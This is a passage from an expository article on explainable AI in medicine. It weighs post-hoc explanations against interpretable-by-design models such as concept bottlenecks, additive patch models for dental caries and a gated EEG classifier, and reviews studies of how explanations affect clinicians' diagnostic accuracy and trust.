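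*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by considering regulation. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are black boxes, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, reports the argument that clinicians care more about whether a tool works than about how it reaches an output, provided the tool has been validated. It also warns that clinicians may mistake an explanation based on correlations for a causal one.

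Rudin could accept most of this, since she distrusts post-hoc explanations too. But Ghassemi also doubts that transparent models help people notice mistakes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a study she cites, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people who saw a model's formula were less likely to catch its obvious errors than people who saw only its predictions. The participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, so the result may not apply to doctors reading a risk score in their own field, but it does show that a readable model won't necessarily make its users more careful. Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it was developed on.

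Tests on past records are not enough for models that influence treatment. In both the training and test data from the pneumonia project, patients with asthma had usually received intensive care and survived. A model that gave them a low risk would therefore have scored better than one that didn't. Testing the model on another hospital's data would not have revealed this error if that hospital also treated asthma aggressively. The error becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses the predictions to decide on treatment. A clinical trial could detect it then, but only after putting patients at risk.

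Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept some of the criticisms but argue that validation alone can't prevent a loss of human control over medical AI. Grote, a philosopher, compares post-hoc explanation with two alternatives: reliabilism, which bases trust on a model's record of being right, and interpretability by design. He considers interpretability by design the most promising for ensuring that models work in new settings and for helping clinicians make decisions with them.

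Readable models still need validation. A model with 56 sensible graphs can predict badly at a hospital with different patients or laboratory equipment, and the graphs would not show this.

### Do attention models meet Rudin's standard?

An attention weight is part of the model's own computation, so Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong because they imitate the model doesn't apply to it. When the weight is 0.70, the network multiplies a vector by 0.70. But this multiplication is only one step between an encoder that nobody can interpret and an output layer that the heat map leaves out.

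Two requirements help to separate the designs. A person should be able to check the arithmetic that turns the displayed numbers into the output, and to see how the patient's data lead to those numbers. The pneumonia model meets both. Anyone can read the effect of asthma from its graph before the model is applied to any patient, and if the model has no interaction term involving asthma, the effect on the logit is the same for everyone.

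RETAIN meets only the arithmetic requirement. It computes new weights for each patient, so no fixed set of graphs could show in advance how a medical code would affect the prediction. A heat map of attention weights over a clinical note meets neither requirement.

### Self-explaining networks and concept bottlenecks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to make a flexible network behave like a linear model around each input. In its simplest form, the output is

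f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

where each hᵢ is a concept, either an input feature or something the network has learned, and θᵢ is its relevance for this input. RETAIN's formula looks much the same. The difference is a training penalty that discourages θ from changing abruptly when the concepts change slightly.

Suppose creatinine is a concept with a relevance of 0.8. If creatinine rises by 0.1 and all relevances stay the same, the output rises by 0.08. Without the penalty, the same small rise could also change the relevance of creatinine and every other concept, and the output might even fall. The penalty makes the displayed relevance a better guide to the effect of small changes, but not necessarily of large ones. Learned concepts may also have no obvious medical meaning.

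A concept bottleneck uses concepts people have defined (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). For a knee X-ray, one part of the network might estimate whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space has narrowed. A second part then grades the arthritis from these estimates alone. If a radiologist sees that the network has missed a bone spur, she can correct the estimate and get a new grade.

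The weakness of this design is leakage, where the concept values carry information about things other than the concept. Estimates of 0.62 and 0.68 for bone spurs both mean "probably present", but the second part of the network can treat them differently. If the two parts train together, the first can learn to use such small differences to encode something else about the image, such as the type of X-ray machine. The masks that Jethani and colleagues studied encoded predictions in a similar way. Rounding each estimate to yes or no leaves much less room for leakage but discards uncertainty about the concept. If the two parts train separately, the first isn't trained to encode extra information, although some may still leak. Even without leakage, a clinician can't see how the network recognised the bone spur.

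### Adding up patches of a dental X-ray

Additive patch models don't need predefined concepts. They score each patch of an image separately and combine the scores by a simple rule, as MedicalPatchNet does by averaging. Bergner, Rohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification*, use a weighted version to detect tooth decay. Each patch k gets a probability of decay pₖ and a weight wₖ between 0 and 1. The prediction for the whole X-ray is

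ŷ = Σ wₖpₖ / max(Σ wₖ, 1)

Unlike ordinary attention pooling, this network classifies the patches before combining them, so every term in the sum is a probability multiplied by a weight. Each weight comes from its own sigmoid, so all the weights can be close to 0 on an X-ray of healthy teeth.

This lets us calculate exactly how the prediction changes when patch i leaves the sum. Bergner and colleagues state a simplified rule, that the prediction falls by wᵢpᵢ if the remaining weights total less than 1 and otherwise stays the same. The equation for ŷ gives three cases, where W is the total weight of all the patches.

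| Condition | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| W is at most 1 | −wᵢpᵢ |
| W is above 1, but W − wᵢ is below 1 | (W − 1)ŷ − wᵢpᵢ |
| W − wᵢ is at least 1 | wᵢ(ŷ − pᵢ)/(W − wᵢ) |

Suppose two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The prediction is 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64, and removing the first patch lowers it by exactly 0.54. If both weights are 1, the prediction is the average of the two probabilities, 0.70. Removing the first patch lowers it to 0.50, and removing the second raises it to 0.90. With this averaging, removing a patch leaves the prediction unchanged only if the patch's probability equals the prediction for the whole image, for example when two equally decayed patches each have a probability of 0.9. The formula for the change under averaging has the same form as the earlier one for deleting an entry from a record.

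Bergner and colleagues trained the model on labels from dental records, using a collection of 38,174 X-rays from 9,780 patients, and tested it on 355 X-rays that dentists had marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) was 73.6%, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary network it was built on. On X-rays of single teeth, it was 75.7%, compared with 75.1%. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, so making the output readable did not measurably reduce accuracy.

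However, the patches come from the feature map of a convolutional network rather than the X-ray itself. Each patch's score can therefore depend on pixels outside the patch, and covering a tooth could also change the scores of its neighbours. The formula gives the exact effect of removing a score from the sum, which may not match the effect of removing decay from the image. An older attention model that cut its patches from the X-ray itself didn't have this problem, but it was less accurate, at 67.3% with small patches and 70.7% with larger ones. Bergner and colleagues conclude from this that context beyond the patch is crucial.

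### An EEG model that predicts only from gated evidence

In *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (August 2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues applied a similar idea to EEG. They use a large pretrained network, left unchanged, to turn a recording into a grid of vectors, one for each electrode and time segment. The part they add then makes the diagnosis in four steps.

First, the model averages the grid over electrodes to get one vector for each time segment, and over time to get one vector for each electrode. Second, it scales these vectors with sigmoid gates and averages them into one summary over time and one over electrodes. Third, it turns each summary into a range of plausible values for a common vector z of 64 numbers and combines the two ranges, giving more weight to the more certain one. Both summaries describe the same recording, so the model discounts them to avoid counting the same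 evidence twice. Fourth, a small classifier makes the prediction from z alone.

The vector z is the bottleneck. A training penalty limits how much information about the recording can pass through it, and the classifier receives nothing else from the pretrained network. The table gives balanced accuracies in percent for five of the six tasks. The results in the first three columns come from the same pretrained network, and the last column gives the best result from five other models.

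| Task | Linear classifier | Gates without the bottleneck | Gates with the bottleneck | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal recording | 79.0 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| Type of event | 46.7 | 46.8 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| Seizure | 74.2 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 61.7 |
| Depression | 54.2 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 56.8 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 64.2 |

On the sixth task, grading cognitive decline in four stages, the model tied with the best alternative at 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy when the pretrained network stayed the same. But a hospital could choose another network, and a different design scored more than six points higher for depression and cerebrovascular disease. These two datasets are private and small, with 159 and 83 people.

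The equations also don't fully support the term "evidence-only". The summary over time averages all the electrodes before any electrode gate applies, so an electrode with a gate of 0 can still affect the prediction through the time segments. The pretrained network may also have mixed information between electrodes before the gates act. A gate of 0 therefore doesn't prove to a clinician that the prediction was unaffected by that part of the scalp.

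### Sparse and stable gates that ignore the patient

Wang, Yu and colleagues added two training penalties to make the gates informative. One penalizes large gates, so that the model selects little, and the other penalizes gates that change when the recording changes slightly. They prove that these penalties don't ensure that the gates depend on the patient. If every gate is 0.1 for every patient, the first penalty is small and the second is exactly zero. The displayed gates would then look selective and consistent but contain no information about the patient.

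In the model for cerebrovascular disease, the time gates averaged 0.998 with a standard deviation of about 0.00008, so every patient's display would be nearly identical. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested whether such gates mattered by setting them all to the same value and varying it. Lowering them from 0.999 to 0 reduced balanced accuracy by 7.3 points, which they interpret as a weak effect. But the model's balanced accuracy averaged 58.0%, and chance is 50%. If this run started near the average, losing 7.3 points would erase nearly all of its advantage over chance.

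For depression, accuracy fell by 44.1 points when the gates moved from 0.6 to 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy of 58.8%, because a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis scores 50%. This test shows only whether the general level of the gates matters, and replacing each patient's gates with the average, as Shu and colleagues did for prostate scans, would show whether the differences between patients matter.

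Another audit ranked time segments and electrodes by their gate values and scored each ranking as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. A random ranking should score about 0. The time gates scored 0.161 for abnormal recordings, 0.150 for event types and 0.098 for seizures, so they identified useful segments. The electrode gates scored 0.061, −0.003 and −0.010 on the same tasks, so they were no better than random for event types and seizures.

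According to the paper, its design improves on post-hoc explanations in these audits. The main comparison applies integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, to every model, so it compares the models with one another and doesn't test whether gates improve on a post-hoc method. The results are also mixed. For abnormal recordings, the score for time segments was 0.169 with the bottleneck and 0.058 with the linear classifier, but for seizures the linear classifier scored higher, at 0.127 against 0.098.

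The gates can also carry information that has nothing to do with disease. A separate classifier given only the electrode gates identified the person recorded 30.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance. Without a bottleneck the figure was 43.1%, so the bottleneck reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it. The model's final outputs revealed almost nothing about identity.

### How explanations affect the people who read them

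Even a faithful explanation helps patients only if it improves what clinicians do. User studies often measure how much people like or trust an explanation, but people can like or trust one that doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. In a randomised online survey, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

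| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the percentage points lost to the biased models, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped slightly or not at all, but they didn't protect clinicians from a biased model. The heat maps were post-hoc explanations of images, so the result doesn't show how clinicians would respond to a readable model like the one for pneumonia. A graph in which age alone determines the risk might be easier to question than a red patch on an X-ray.

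Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied attention weights directly in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a category for each article, and the display either left the abstract plain or showed each word's attention weight by background colour, text brightness or a bar under the word.

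On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' reported average ratings for the helpfulness of the highlighted words ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6, while the model's predicted probability averaged more than 4. The bars, which show the weights most precisely, got the lowest ratings, although the weights were computed the same way for every display. The ratings therefore depended partly on the graphics and don't measure how faithful the weights were. The experts reported less mental demand with background colour than with plain text (37.2 against 46.1 on a workload questionnaire), but they felt most successful and least frustrated with plain text. The study didn't report whether highlighting made their classifications more accurate, and five people are too few to establish whether it helps.

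Radiologists were even less impressed in a study of distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a network that uses an attention gate to combine the overall context of an MRI scan with local detail. It was 94.8% accurate in cross-validation on 1,371 images. Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience examined its saliency maps for five images. They complained the maps were too broad and highlighted irrelevant areas, and none agreed that they were specific. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

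The radiologists' doubts about the maps were justified. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred the pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the most highlighted and the other with the least. The predicted probability differed by an average of only 0.002 between the runs, so the ranking of the pixels had almost no connection with the output. But the radiologists also distrusted the model, which was usually right. The study had no group that saw the predictions without the maps, so it can't show that the maps caused this distrust. It also didn't test whether the radiologists diagnosed patients better or worse with the maps.
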